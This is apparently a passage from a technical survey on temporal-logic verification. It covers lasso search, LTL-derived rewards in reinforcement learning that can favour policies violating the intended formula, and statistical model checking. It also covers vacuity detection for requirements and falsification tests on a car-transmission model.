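Lasso search has to recognize when a system returns to an earlier state. A simulator's output may not show this. The jammed arbiter and the busy one, for example, both output nothing. A simulation of the car transmission that records speed, engine speed and gear may also come close to an earlier state without repeating it. A near repetition does not by itself prove that the system can loop forever, because small differences can add up until the system stops repeating its earlier behavior.

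The search also has to return to a state and try another continuation, or replay a loop to confirm it. MaceMC does this by restarting the program and repeating the same choices, which works only because it controls message delivery, random numbers and comparisons of clock times. Twins lacks this control over individual messages, so the HotStuff study has candidate loops but no replays of them.

Finally, the search needs the right fairness assumptions. In the four-state arbiter, the loop is realistic if the disk always has priority, but not if the arbiter is sure to choose the camera sooner or later. An engineer can state the second case as the assumption that if the arbiter has to choose infinitely often, it chooses the camera infinitely often. The search then ignores any loop that contains "asked" but not "granting". This removes the only violating loop, so the search reports that the requirement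 holds.

If the real arbiter does give the disk priority, that result is wrong, because the assumption has excluded the behaviour that starves the camera. Leaving out fairness can instead produce false alarms. Decouchant and colleagues do not check fairness, so their method could report a loop in which the network delays messages forever, although HotStuff guarantees progress only if the network eventually delivers them. A fairness assumption therefore needs to be justified by the design of the arbiter or the behaviour of the network before anyone relies on a search that uses it.

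## Small decision processes: learned policies that postpone the goal

Lasso search takes a system's behaviour as given, whereas reinforcement learning derives behaviour from a reward. Even a reward computed from a correct formula can favour a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that violates the formula. This happens in Markov decision processes (MDPs) with only a handful of states. An MDP consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action.

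### Two couriers and one discount factor

Suppose the courier has to keep emptying a mailbox, and let p be "the courier is at the mailbox". The requirement G F p means that at every step another visit still lies ahead, so the courier visits the mailbox infinitely often. Researchers commonly turn such a formula into a reward by translating it into a Büchi automaton and giving 1 whenever the automaton is in an accepting state. For G F p, the courier receives 1 per visit.

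Most learning algorithms maximize a discounted sum, in which a reward at step t has the weight γ^t for some discount factor γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, compare two policies:

- Policy A visits p at steps 10, 20, 30 and so on forever. Its return is 0.9^10 + 0.9^20 + … = 0.9^10 / (1 − 0.9^10), or about 0.54.
- Policy B visits p at step 1, then drives into a storeroom whose door locks behind it for good. Its return is 0.9.

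Policy A satisfies the requirement and policy B violates it, but B receives more reward, so a learner that maximizes this reward perfectly will choose B.

A higher discount factor helps in this case. At γ = 0.95, A earns 1.49 and B earns 0.95. But if the building is larger and A can visit only every 70 steps, B again earns more even at γ = 0.99, with 0.99 against A's 0.98. Nobody can pick a safe γ in advance, because how often a good policy can reach the mailbox is unknown before learning starts.

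In other cases, raising the discount factor does not help. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) describes an agent with a single choice. The safe action leads to an accepting state that the agent then visits every second step forever. The risky action leads with probability α to an accepting state that it visits at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. The returns are 1/(1 − γ²) for the safe action and α/(1 − γ) for the risky one. At γ = 0.9 and α = 0.6, these are 5.26 and 6, so the learner chooses the risky action despite a 40 percent chance of failing forever. The paper states that the risky action has the higher return for every γ once α exceeds one half. Its formula gives a threshold of 1/(1 + γ), which is 0.53 at γ = 0.9 and falls towards one half as γ approaches 1, so raising γ makes the risky action slightly more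 attractive.

Using the average reward per step instead of the discounted sum does not remove the gamble either, because the safe action averages one half and the risky one averages α. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) had already given a similar example for average reward.

### Discounting visits instead of steps

Voloshin and colleagues propose eventual discounting as a remedy. The weight of a reward shrinks by the factor γ after each visit to an accepting state and stays the same between visits. Policy A then scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and policy B scores 1.

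The score multiplied by 1 − γ approximates the probability of satisfying the formula. This scaled score is 1 for A, which is correct, and 0.1 for B, whose true probability is 0. The error comes entirely from visits on runs that later fail. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring policy's probability of satisfying the formula falls short of the best possible by at most 2 ln(1/γ) times the largest average number of visits that any policy makes on its failing runs.

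That number can be enormous. For example, a courier that enters the storeroom with probability one in a million on each round fails with probability 1, but only after about a million visits on average. At γ = 0.9 it scores 9.9999 out of 10. The bound is not useful here unless γ is extremely close to 1.

Hahn and colleagues use a mathematically equivalent construction. After each accepting transition, the process jumps to a sink state with probability 1 − ζ, and the agent maximizes its chance of reaching the sink. If ζ = γ, that chance equals the scaled score above. One of their test models, called "deferred", offers two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions throughout but ends where no more occur. The second has none until it reaches a part of the model where they recur forever, so only the second satisfies the objective.

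They ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at each value of ζ. When ζ was low, the two chains received equal learned values, and the policy chose between them at random. In theory the second chain has a higher value for every ζ below 1, but the difference can be too small for Q-learning to detect. At ζ = 0.5, for example, the chance of having reached the sink after 20 accepting transitions is 0.999999. As ζ approached 1, the learned policy switched abruptly to the second chain.

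### The price: any delay is acceptable

Eventual discounting gives a score of 10 both to a courier that visits the mailbox every ten steps and to one that visits every million steps. It also gives 10 to a courier that doubles its wait before each new visit, although that policy fails the promptness condition of Kupferman and colleagues. All three policies satisfy G F p, so the score is consistent with the formula, and nothing in training discourages deferral.

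Jackermeier and Abate (2024) object to this indifference in *DeepLTL*. They discount every step instead, and accept that the resulting policy may not have the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

A second reward can turn the indifference into a preference for delay. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, look for the policy that maximizes a separate reward among those with the highest eventual-discounting score. If the courier received that separate reward for every step on its charging dock, waiting longer between visits would increase the reward without lowering its score for satisfying the formula.

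Shah and colleagues report that, in practice, learned policies often ignore the formula because they earn no reward from it until they complete a whole round of the task. In one simulation, an agent has to keep visiting a red, a green and a yellow region while avoiding a blue one, and it gets a separate reward for entering small purple regions. When trained on the plain sum of the two rewards, the agent went to the purple regions and never did its rounds, so its deferral violated the formula. To address this, Shah and colleagues add rewards for partial progress, such as reaching red and then yellow, along whichever cycle of the automaton the agent has followed furthest.

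### Discounted LTL: penalizing delay by changing the formula's meaning

Discounted LTL builds the penalty for delay into the logic itself by assigning each trace a number between 0 and 1 instead of a truth value. In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023), F p has the value λ^n if p first holds at step n, and 0 if it never holds. G p has the value 1 − λ^n if p first fails at step n, and 1 if it never fails. For G F p, a stretch of m steps without p that starts at step n has a penalty of λ^n(1 − λ^m), and the value of the trace is 1 minus the largest penalty.

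With λ = 0.9 and steps counted from 0, policy A's largest penalty is 0.65, from the ten steps before its first visit, which leaves a value of 0.35. Policy B's endless stretch begins at step 2 and has a penalty of 0.81, which leaves 0.19. The table compares the three scores, all with a factor of 0.9.

| Policy | Satisfies G F p? | Ordinary discounting | Eventual discounting | Discounted LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
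| A: every 10 steps forever | yes | 0.54 | 10 | 0.35 |
| Every 1,000 steps forever | yes | almost 0 | 10 | almost 0 |
| B: once at step 1 | no | 0.90 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Every 10 steps, 100 times, then never again | no | 0.54 | 9.9997 | 0.35 |

Discounted LTL ranks A above B, but it does not always favour policies that satisfy the original formula. If A could visit only every 16 steps, its value would drop to 0.185, below B's. The problem in the last row is harder to fix, because a courier that stops after its hundredth visit scores practically the same as A under all three rules, so training barely discourages stopping.

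Discounting also rewards postponing a violation. Under G ¬collision with λ = 0.9, a courier whose first crash is at step 100 scores 0.99997. Even a formula that no trace can satisfy may get a fairly high value. Alur and colleagues give the example G p ∧ F ¬p, which means "p always holds, and at some point it does not". The value of a conjunction is the smaller of its two parts' values, so with λ = 0.99 the best policy keeps p true for 69 steps and then makes it false, for a value of almost 0.5.

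Separate discount factors for the two operators would let a specification's author tolerate long gaps and still give weight to the distant future. However, Alur and colleagues show that the best policy may need unlimited memory when the factors differ. If all factors are equal, a reward machine can compute the value and a policy with finite memory is enough.

### A reward that misses an objective every run could meet

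Some formulas need a more complicated automaton, which adds another way for the reward to go wrong. A deterministic Büchi automaton cannot express F G g, "from some point on, g always holds", but a deterministic Rabin automaton can. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of sets of transitions, each with a good set and a bad set. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes good transitions infinitely often and bad ones only finitely often.

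In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues proposed training one policy per pair, rewarding good transitions and penalizing bad ones. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for a suitable pair and a large enough penalty, every policy that maximizes the reward also satisfies it with probability 1. Hahn and colleagues refuted this claim with a counterexample on a four-cell grid.

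The agent starts in cell (0,0). Proposition g0 is true in (0,1), g1 is true in (1,0), and b is true in (1,1). The action "rest" keeps the agent where it is. The action "go" moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p, here a number, and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The requirement is

(F G g0 ∨ F G g1) ∧ G ¬b.

The agent should stay in one of the two g cells forever and never enter b. It can do so with certainty by choosing "go" once and then resting wherever it lands.

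The reward for the first pair recognizes only F G g0. If the agent lands in (1,0), resting there satisfies the requirement, but this reward penalizes every step because g0 is false. The agent does better to choose "go" again. It then enters b with probability p and returns to the start with probability 1 − p. Write x for its chance of eventually reaching (0,1). Then

x = p + (1 − p)(1 − p)x, so x = 1/(2 − p).

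By the same reasoning, the best policy for the second pair reaches (1,0) with probability 1/(1 + p). For p = 1/2, the outcomes are:

| Policy | Stays in g0 | Stays in g1 | Enters b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go once, then rest | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Best for the first pair's reward | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Best for the second pair's reward | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Each reward counts half of the acceptable outcomes as failures, and the agent risks a real violation to avoid them. No penalty is large enough to change this. This fault is easy to test for, unlike policy B's locked storeroom, because entering b is a bad prefix, so a falsifier that simulates the trained policy would find a violation in about one in three runs.

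Hahn and colleagues avoid the problem by using limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which have no pairs. Such an automaton may make a single guess, for example that "g0 will hold from now on", and the learner decides when to make it. In the grid, the agent can wait until it has landed and then guess correctly. On 21 models with 3 to 122 states, the probabilities their learner found matched those from a model checker. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) points out that, in general, such methods solve the original problem only as an added parameter approaches a limit. In Hahn and colleagues' method, that parameter is ζ.

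### Average reward for goals that forgive any beginning

Average reward ranks the two couriers correctly, since A earns 0.1 per step and B earns 0. The difficulty was with the gamble, which requires a dead end. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) exclude dead ends by assuming that the MDP is communicating, meaning that some policy can get from any state to any other.

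They also restrict the formulas to absolute liveness. A satisfiable formula φ is an absolute liveness property if it is equivalent to F φ, so a run that later satisfies φ counts as satisfying it however the run began. In a communicating MDP, the best achievable probability of satisfying such a formula is either 0 or 1, so an optimal policy never has to risk failure for a chance of success.

G F p is an absolute liveness property, but the courier's rule G(request → F delivered) is only a liveness property. If one request is never delivered and no other arrives, the run violates the rule, but every suffix that starts after the request satisfies it. Putting F in front of the rule makes it an absolute liveness property, but the new formula also accepts the run with the undelivered request.

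The learner works on the product of the MDP and the automaton, and this product may contain dead ends even if the MDP has none. Kazemi and colleagues constructed a reward machine that keeps the product communicating, so the agent can learn in one continuous run without being reset to a starting state. They proved convergence and later extended their results to some MDPs in which certain states cannot reach each other. In their experiments without resets, the method did better than competitors based on discounting.

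They also allow a secondary average reward, to be maximized among the policies that satisfy the formula. This reintroduces deferral. If the dock gives a reward for every step spent on it, a courier that doubles its wait there after each visit still satisfies G F p and earns the dock's full average reward.

### Finding the trap when the model is known

Once someone fixes the policy, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a process with only chance left in it. A finite chain eventually enters a closed class with probability 1. This is a set of states that can all reach one another and that the chain can never leave. Inside the class, the chain visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. To check G F p, a program therefore needs to:

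1. combine the MDP with the policy, including any memory the policy uses;
2. find the closed classes that the chain can reach;
3. look in each of them for a state where p is true.

The probability that the policy violates G F p is the probability that it enters a closed class with no state where p holds. For policy B, the storeroom is a closed class by itself, so that probability is 1. For other LTL formulas, the program applies the same method to the product of the chain and a deterministic Rabin automaton.

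Here, unlike in the previous section's lasso search, a loop counts only if the chain cannot leave it. If the four-state arbiter chooses between camera and disk by a coin flip, the chain can leave the loop that starves the camera, so the violation has probability 0.

The check can also run before training. An end component is a set of states, with some of their actions, in which a policy can stay forever and reach every state from every other. If p holds nowhere in an end component, some policy could stay there and never visit the mailbox again. Listing these components is a search over controllers, and it shows which traps a badly designed reward could lead a learner into.

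A known model also makes slow policies detectable. If the chain spends one in a million steps at p in the long run, visits to p are a million steps apart on average.

### Finding the trap from samples

Without a model, a tester cannot know whether the door will open for a courier that has been in the storeroom for a long time. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) shows that the only extra information the tester needs is a lower bound on the probabilities of all possible transitions.

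Suppose every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01. If the storeroom had an exit, each step there would miss it with a probability of at most 0.99. The chance of missing that exit on all 688 visits to the state would be at most 0.99^688, or just under 0.001.

The full method has to allow for more than one suspicious set of states, because a run may circle in several places before it reaches a closed class. It works as follows:

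1. Simulate the chain and record which transitions occur.
2. Whenever the run appears to be confined to a set of states, treat that set as a candidate and start counting visits.
3. If the run leaves the set or the set grows, drop the candidate and wait for the next one.
4. Stop when the run has visited every state of the current candidate often enough, and declare the set closed.

Each new candidate requires more visits than the last, which keeps the sum of the error probabilities within the chosen limit. For a limit of 0.001 and transition probabilities of at least 0.01, the first candidate needs about 757 visits to each of its states, and each later candidate needs about 69 more than the one before. The program then checks whether the candidate set of states satisfies the formula. Repeating this over many runs gives a statistical test of whether the policy satisfies the formula with at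 least a given probability.

The tester here doesn't need to know the number of states, whereas in the arbiter example a tester could refute an "eventually" by knowing the maximum number. One protocol model in the experiments by Daca and colleagues had about 1.7 quadrillion states and a smallest probability of one half. Their method took 31 seconds, while the exact model checker ran out of time. On another model, with a smallest probability of about one in two million, their method took 570 seconds and the exact checker took 1.4 seconds.

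The verdict is reliable only if the assumed bound is correct. If the storeroom door opens with probability one in a million per step, then after 757 steps the method will almost certainly conclude, wrongly, that the courier is trapped. As in lasso search, the tester must also be able to tell the states apart.

Measuring a delay takes far more data than finding a trap. Daca and colleagues extend their method to long-run averages, such as the fraction of steps spent at p. For a closed class of ten states, with the same bound and error probability, their formulas require about 260 billion visits to each state to guarantee an estimate of that fraction to within 0.01. That margin is still too wide to distinguish one visit to p every thousand steps from one every million.

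### What no learner can guarantee

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove a limit that applies to every learning algorithm, so the need for extra knowledge is not a weakness of one method. An algorithm here is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) if, after a limited number of samples and with probability at least 1 − δ, it outputs a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Such an algorithm exists for a formula only if the formula is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H labels of any trace decide whether the trace satisfies the formula.

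Their argument uses two small MDPs. In both, the agent starts in state g with two actions, and the goal is F h, "eventually reach h". In the first MDP, action 1 leads to h with probability p, action 2 leads to a dead end q with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in g. In the second MDP the actions are swapped. The right action satisfies the goal with probability 1 and the wrong one with probability 0. An agent that has not yet seen any transition out of g can only guess, and after N attempts it is still in that position with a probability of at least (1 − p)^N. To succeed with probability 1 − δ in both MDPs, it needs at least

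N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, this is 161 if p is 0.01, about 16,000 if p is one in ten thousand, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. No fixed number covers every p. The result holds even if the learner may restart from any state it likes. Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on such problems, and the number of samples needed for a 90 percent success rate rose steeply as p fell.

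A learner whose goal is G ¬q, "never reach q", also fails on the same two MDPs, although that goal is a safety property. A finite run can refute a safety formula, but learning which policy is best at satisfying it takes more than one run. A deadline alone therefore does not make the courier's rule learnable in this sense. G(request → F[0,10] delivered) still applies to an unlimited number of future requests, so whoever writes the rule would also have to limit the period it covers, for example to the first day.

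Discounted LTL is PAC-learnable, but only because it gives so little weight to the distant future. With λ = 0.9 and p = 0.0001, the right action in the example has a value of about 0.0009 and the wrong one has a value of 0. For most purposes both count as nearly optimal, although the right action is certain to reach h and the wrong one never does.

### An adversary rewarded for a liveness violation

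The theorem also rules out a PAC guarantee for a policy trained to make the courier fail. Suppose an adversary controls the corridor doors, and its goal is F G ¬p, the negation of G F p. It wants the courier, from some point on, never to reach the mailbox again. If the first H labels decide whether a formula is true, they also decide its negation, so the negation of a non-finitary formula is non-finitary too, and the theorem covers the adversary's goal. If the adversary finds no way to make the courier fail after a million training steps, the decisive door may have a one-in-a-million effect that the adversary has not seen.

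Its successes are also ambiguous, because the training program cannot observe F G ¬p and has to reward something else. If it gives a reward of 1 for every step without a visit, with γ = 0.9, an adversary that keeps the courier away forever receives 10, and one that delays a single visit until step 100 receives 9.99997. Average reward is hardly better, because an adversary that lets the courier through once every million steps receives 0.999999 per step, against 1 for a permanent blockade. Time limits on training runs add more ambiguity. Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026) observe in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* that, in recorded robot data, a run that timed out looks the same as one in which the policy failed.

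An adversary can still suggest possible violations. After training, a tester can freeze the adversary and the courier, which turns the whole system into a Markov chain. The tester can then look for a closed class without p, either in a model or by the method of Daca and colleagues. The lower bound on probabilities then has to cover the policies' random choices as well as the building. A trained network may choose some action with probability one in a million, and with a bound that low, the test needs about 7.6 million visits to each state instead of 757. Freezing the policies so that they always take their most probable action avoids this, but the result then applies to the deterministic versions and not to the trained policies.

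## Requests that never arrive: requirements that pass vacuously

A requirement passes vacuously when part of its formula doesn't affect the verdict, typically because nobody made a request. The log then contains no open request, unlike the log of a courier that postpones a delivery. In the extreme case, the formula is true whatever the system does.

Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, report such a case from an online survey of people who knew temporal logic. The task was to formalize a requirement for a car: at some time in the first 30 seconds, its speed v goes above 100 and then stays there for 20 seconds. One participant wrote:

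F[0,30](v > 100 → G[0,20](v > 100))

No car can violate this formula. If v is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, as it is for a parked car, the implication is true at that moment, which is enough to satisfy F. Otherwise, v is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, so G[0,20](v > 100) is true at time 0, and so is the implication.

A falsifier would not reveal the mistake. In the transmission model, the car starts at rest, so the implication has a robustness of 100 at time 0. Because F takes the largest value in its window, every run scores 100 unless the car's speed stays above 200 for 20 seconds. With ten trials of 1,500 simulations each, the optimizer would receive the same number 15,000 times and report no violation.

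The correct formula uses "and" instead of the arrow: F[0,30](v > 100 ∧ G[0,20](v > 100)). An implication usually belongs under "always", where it applies every time the trigger occurs, because under "eventually" a single moment without the trigger satisfies the formula.

Researchers look for vacuity in a formula, in a model or in a recorded test, and the cost differs greatly.

| What the check needs | What it asks | Cost |
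|---|---|---|
| The formula | Is part of it irrelevant in every system? | For timed formulas, exponential memory in the worst case |
| The formula and a model | Is part of it irrelevant in every run of this system? | About one extra model check for each part |
| The formula and a recorded test | Did the trigger occur in this test? | Grows with the number of implications and the sizes of formula and recording |

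### Checking the formula by itself

Dokhanchi and colleagues check a formula in three stages and return it to its author at the first failure. Each stage uses a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for a trace on which a given formula is true.

1. Validity. The solver looks for a trace that satisfies the formula and for one that violates it. If it finds no violating trace, the formula is a tautology.
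2. Redundancy. If the formula joins several requirements with "and", the solver looks for a trace that violates one of them and satisfies the rest. If there is none, that requirement adds nothing.
3. Vacuity. The program rewrites each a → b as ¬a ∨ b and moves all negations next to the propositions. It then replaces one literal, meaning a proposition or its negation, with "false". This can only make the formula stricter. If every trace that satisfies the original also satisfies the stricter version, the literal has no effect.

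For example, the condition v > 100 has no effect in F[0,10](v > 100 ∨ F[0,10](v > 80)). A car above 100 is also above 80, so replacing v > 100 with "false" gives an equivalent formula, F[0,10] F[0,10](v > 80).

The solver would miss this if it treated "v > 100" and "v > 80" as unrelated propositions, so the program first divides the speeds into non-overlapping ranges, here "above 100" and "above 80 but at most 100". With n overlapping conditions, it may need up to about 2^n ranges.

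Dokhanchi and colleagues applied the checks to formulas from an earlier study with 30 participants. Twenty came from a university and had little or no experience with requirements. The other ten worked in industry and had experience with requirements, though not necessarily with formal logic. Each participant received ten requirements in English and formalized them in VISPEC, a graphical editor that turns diagrams into formulas.

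| Stage | Formulas checked | Failed | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 87 | 5 | F[0,30](v > 100 → G[0,20](v > 100)) |
| Redundancy | 82 | 9 | F[0,30](v > 100) ∧ F[0,20](v > 100) |
| Vacuity | 73 | 5 | F[0,40]((v > 80 → F[0,20](rpm > 4000)) ∧ G[0,30](v > 100)) |

Of the 87 formulas, 19 (22 percent) failed. The first example is the same tautology the survey participant wrote, so graphical editing did not prevent that mistake.

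The redundancy example was meant to express the same English requirement. Its first half follows from its second, but deleting the first half does not fix the formula, because it still accepts a car that exceeds 100 for only an instant. The redundancy suggests that the author left out the condition "and stays there".

In the vacuity example, G[0,30](v > 100) already requires a speed above 100 at the moment in question, so the range from 80 to 100 has no effect. In the English requirement, each condition applied only if the one before it held, but the formula joins two of them with "and".

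Checking this last formula took eleven hours (39,645 seconds). For two of its four literals, the solver took more than five hours each to show that no distinguishing trace existed. Stopping at the first problem would have halved the time. The vacuity check of one other formula took almost five hours. Most formulas in the study were short enough to check far more quickly, even though satisfiability for this logic is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory.

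If a formula's only temporal operator is G, the program can avoid the slow solver by deleting the time bounds and giving the result to a faster solver for ordinary LTL. An unbounded G is stricter than a bounded one, so any trace that satisfies the unbounded version also satisfies the original. On eight such formulas, the LTL solver was 36 to 333 times as fast.

The 68 formulas that passed may still be wrong. A formula with 120 in place of 100 would pass all three stages, and so does the courier's rule G(request → F delivered). Every part of that rule matters in some system, so whether it passes vacuously depends on the system being checked. If the request button has a broken wire, no request ever arrives and the rule holds even if the courier never delivers anything.

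### Checking the formula against a model

Finding the broken wire requires a model of the system. Beer and colleagues at IBM's Haifa laboratory made vacuous passes a practical concern in 1997, as Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) recount in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*. In the IBM group's experience, about 20 percent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumptions about the environment.

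Beer and colleagues call a part of a formula irrelevant in a model if replacing it with any other formula leaves the verdict unchanged. If the part occurs only once, testing the least favourable replacement is enough. That replacement is either "true" or "false", depending on the negations around the part.

For the arbiter's rule G(request → F grant), the least favourable replacement for "F grant" is "false". The rule then becomes G(request → false), or G ¬request. If the model satisfies this new rule, no run contains a request and the original rule passes vacuously. If it does not, the model checker returns a run with a request as a counterexample. Since the arbiter also satisfies the original rule, the same run contains a later grant, so an engineer can see an example of a request being granted.

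In *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* (2003), Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi call such a run an interesting witness. They extended the method of Beer and colleagues from a limited class of formulas to a much larger one, and checked whether every part of the formula affects the verdict. Purandare and Somenzi's *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* describes vacuous properties as ones that an engineer could strengthen without making them fail.

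A proposition that appears more than once in a formula complicates the definition. For example, G(p → X p) means that once p is true it stays true. In a system with a single state, where p holds, any formula x has the same value at every step. G(x → X x) is therefore true for every x, and the definition classifies p as irrelevant. If the system also has an indicator light that blinks, G(light → X light) is false, so the definition classifies p as relevant, although the light has nothing to do with p.

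Gurfinkel and Chechik developed a definition of vacuity that such additions do not affect. For LTL, checking vacuity under this definition is no harder than ordinary model checking. For CTL, which can also express that some run has a given property, the general problem is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case.

Vacuity checks are now also useful for requirements written by language models. *LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write security properties for computer chips and reports that such models often produce vacuous ones. None of the eleven earlier tools in its comparison checks for vacuity. LASA applies vacuity rules as it generates properties and discards those that are vacuous, which also saves verification time.

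### Checking a recorded test

A tester with only a simulator can still check whether the trigger occurred in a particular run. Dokhanchi and colleagues call a run without the trigger an "antecedent failure". The antecedent is the part of an implication before the arrow.

The check must look for the trigger at the right times. If a rule covers only the first five seconds, a request in second eight does not test it. The program therefore computes an effective interval for each part of the formula, which is the period in which that part can influence the verdict. It starts with [0,0] for the whole formula, because the verdict is the formula's value at time 0, and works inwards:

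- "Not", "and", "or" and "implies" pass their interval on unchanged.
- G[l,u] and F[l,u] add l to the start of the interval and u to its end.

Dokhanchi and colleagues illustrate this with a nested requirement:

G[1,2](F[3,5] b → G[4,6](c → F[0,2] d))

The outer G changes the effective interval from [0,0] to [1,2]. The implication leaves it unchanged, so the antecedent F[3,5] b has the effective interval [1,2]. In the consequent, G[4,6] changes [1,2] to [5,8], which is the effective interval of the antecedent c.

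A monitor then evaluates two formulas on the recording. The first, G[1,2] ¬F[3,5] b, is true if the outer trigger never occurred, meaning that b was false from second 4 to second 7. The second, G[5,8] ¬c, is true if the inner trigger never occurred from second 5 to second 8, the only period when it could matter. If either formula is true, the program reports the corresponding implication as vacuous. It would therefore report a recording in which c is true only in second 10, even though c did occur.

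The check treats the two triggers separately, so it can miss a vacuous pass. Suppose b is true only from second 4 to 4.1. The outer trigger then occurs only from second 1 to 1.1, and the inner rule covers seconds 5 to 7.1. If c is true only at second 7.5, both triggers have occurred within their effective intervals, so the program reports nothing even though d was never required during the run.

Dokhanchi and colleagues ran the falsifier S-TaLiRo on a version of the car transmission and checked every recorded run to see how often tests are vacuous in practice.

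| Requirement | Runs without the trigger |
|---|---|
| No shift from second gear to first and back within 2.5 seconds | 1,989 of 2,000 |
| After a shift into first gear, no further shift for 2.5 seconds | 1,994 of 2,000 |
| If the engine stays at or below 4,500 rpm for 30 seconds, the car stays at or below 85 for the first 10 | 97 of 307 |
| Within 10 seconds the car reaches 80, and from then on the engine stays at or below 4,500 rpm | 1,996 of 2,000 |

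For the second requirement, only six of the 2,000 simulations tested the rule. Someone who saw only "2,000 simulations, no violation" would greatly overestimate the evidence. The share of vacuous runs depends on the inputs as well as the formula. In the 2026 competition, random testing violated a similar first-gear rule about once in 21 simulations, so the trigger must have occurred at least that often.

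The last requirement has a deeper problem that the check does not reveal. Its English version says "and", but the formula contains an implication under "eventually", as in the survey participant's tautology:

F[0,10](v ≥ 80 → G[0,30](rpm ≤ 4500))

If the car starts at rest, as it does in the competition, the implication is true at time 0 and no run can violate the formula. The four runs in which the car reached 80 therefore tested the formula no better than the other 1,996, but only those 1,996 count as vacuous. Checking the formula against the model would reveal the mistake, because replacing the part after the arrow with "false" gives F[0,10](v < 80), which every run from rest satisfies. Checking the formula alone would miss it, because a car that started above 80 could violate the formula.

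The first-gear formula, as printed, shows the opposite case, a fault visible in the formula alone:

G[0,27.5]((¬g1 ∧ F(0,0.04] g1) → G[0,2.5] g1)

The trigger holds just before the shift, when the car is not yet in first gear. But G[0,2.5] g1 requires first gear from that same moment, so every shift into first gear violates the rule. Literal replacement would detect this, because replacing the last g1 with "false" does not change the formula's meaning. The competition's AT5_4 avoids the problem with a ○ before its G. The error may be only a misprint, but it shows that even specialists can miss such errors.

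### Triggering the rule before trying to break it

If most simulations never trigger a rule, a falsifier can first search for an input that makes the rule's antecedent true, then for one that violates the whole formula. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos proposed this two-stage method with Shakiba Yaghoubi in *Vacuity aware falsification for MTL request-response specifications* (2017).

The change matters because ordinary robustness can steer a search away from the trigger, as it does for the competition's AT6a requirement. For that requirement, the two-stage method would first try to keep the engine below 3,000 revolutions per minute.

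Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues tested the method on a Toyota model of an engine's fuel control (*ARCH-COMP17 Category Report*, 2017). A sudden throttle movement, from at most 8.8 degrees to at least 40 or back, triggers the requirement. From one to five seconds after the movement, the error in the air-fuel mixture must stay below 0.008. They had tightened this limit to make violations possible to find. In the first stage, they tried to produce a throttle movement in the first half of the 50-second run, to leave enough time for a violation.

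Each method had 50 runs of at most 100 simulations.

| Search method | Runs that found a violation |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 7 of 50 |
| Random sampling, trigger first | 9 of 50 |
| Simulated annealing | 9 of 50 |
| Simulated annealing, trigger first | 29 of 50 |
| Simulated annealing, with a trigger built into every input | 4 of 50 |

Simulated annealing succeeded three times as often when it searched for the trigger first. For random sampling, the difference is too small to distinguish from chance with 50 runs.

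In the last row's experiment, every input was a single throttle pulse that was certain to trigger the rule, yet the search did no better than the ordinary search. Dokhanchi and colleagues conclude that the hard part of this benchmark is provoking a bad response, not triggering the rule. They also doubt that an earlier trigger helps by leaving more time, because the rule covers only the five seconds after the trigger. But using a single pulse may have excluded inputs that cause violations more easily, such as several throttle movements in a row, so the experiment does not establish why the two-stage search did so well.

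The two-stage method looks for ordinary violations, but its first stage can also expose the loophole. For the courier with the broken button, that stage would never produce a request, however many inputs it tried. A tester could run any falsifier on G ¬request for the same purpose, since any run containing a request violates that formula. If the search finds no such run, requests may be impossible or just rare.

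### Why the formula can serve as its own oracle

Detecting most loopholes requires an oracle from outside the specification, such as a person who notices that only one parcel arrived after ten requests. For antecedent failure, the formula provides a partial oracle. Someone who writes "if a request comes, deliver" presumably expects requests, so a program can test whether the part of the formula before the arrow ever becomes true, which needs no information about parcels.

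This also explains why a finite test is enough to detect a vacuous pass but not deferral. Suppose the courier's log covers a week without a request. The log shows conclusively that this week's test revealed nothing about how the courier handles requests, which is all the flag means. It doesn't show that no request will ever come, because the rule has no time limit and the effective interval of "request" never ends.

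A vacuous pass is sometimes desirable, contrary to the oracle's presumption. For example, the courier robot's owner might require G(collision → X stationary), which says that the robot must be stationary at the next step after any collision. The owner hopes this requirement passes vacuously, because that means no collision occurred, so a warning about it is unhelpful. To test the robot's response, somebody would have to stage a collision.

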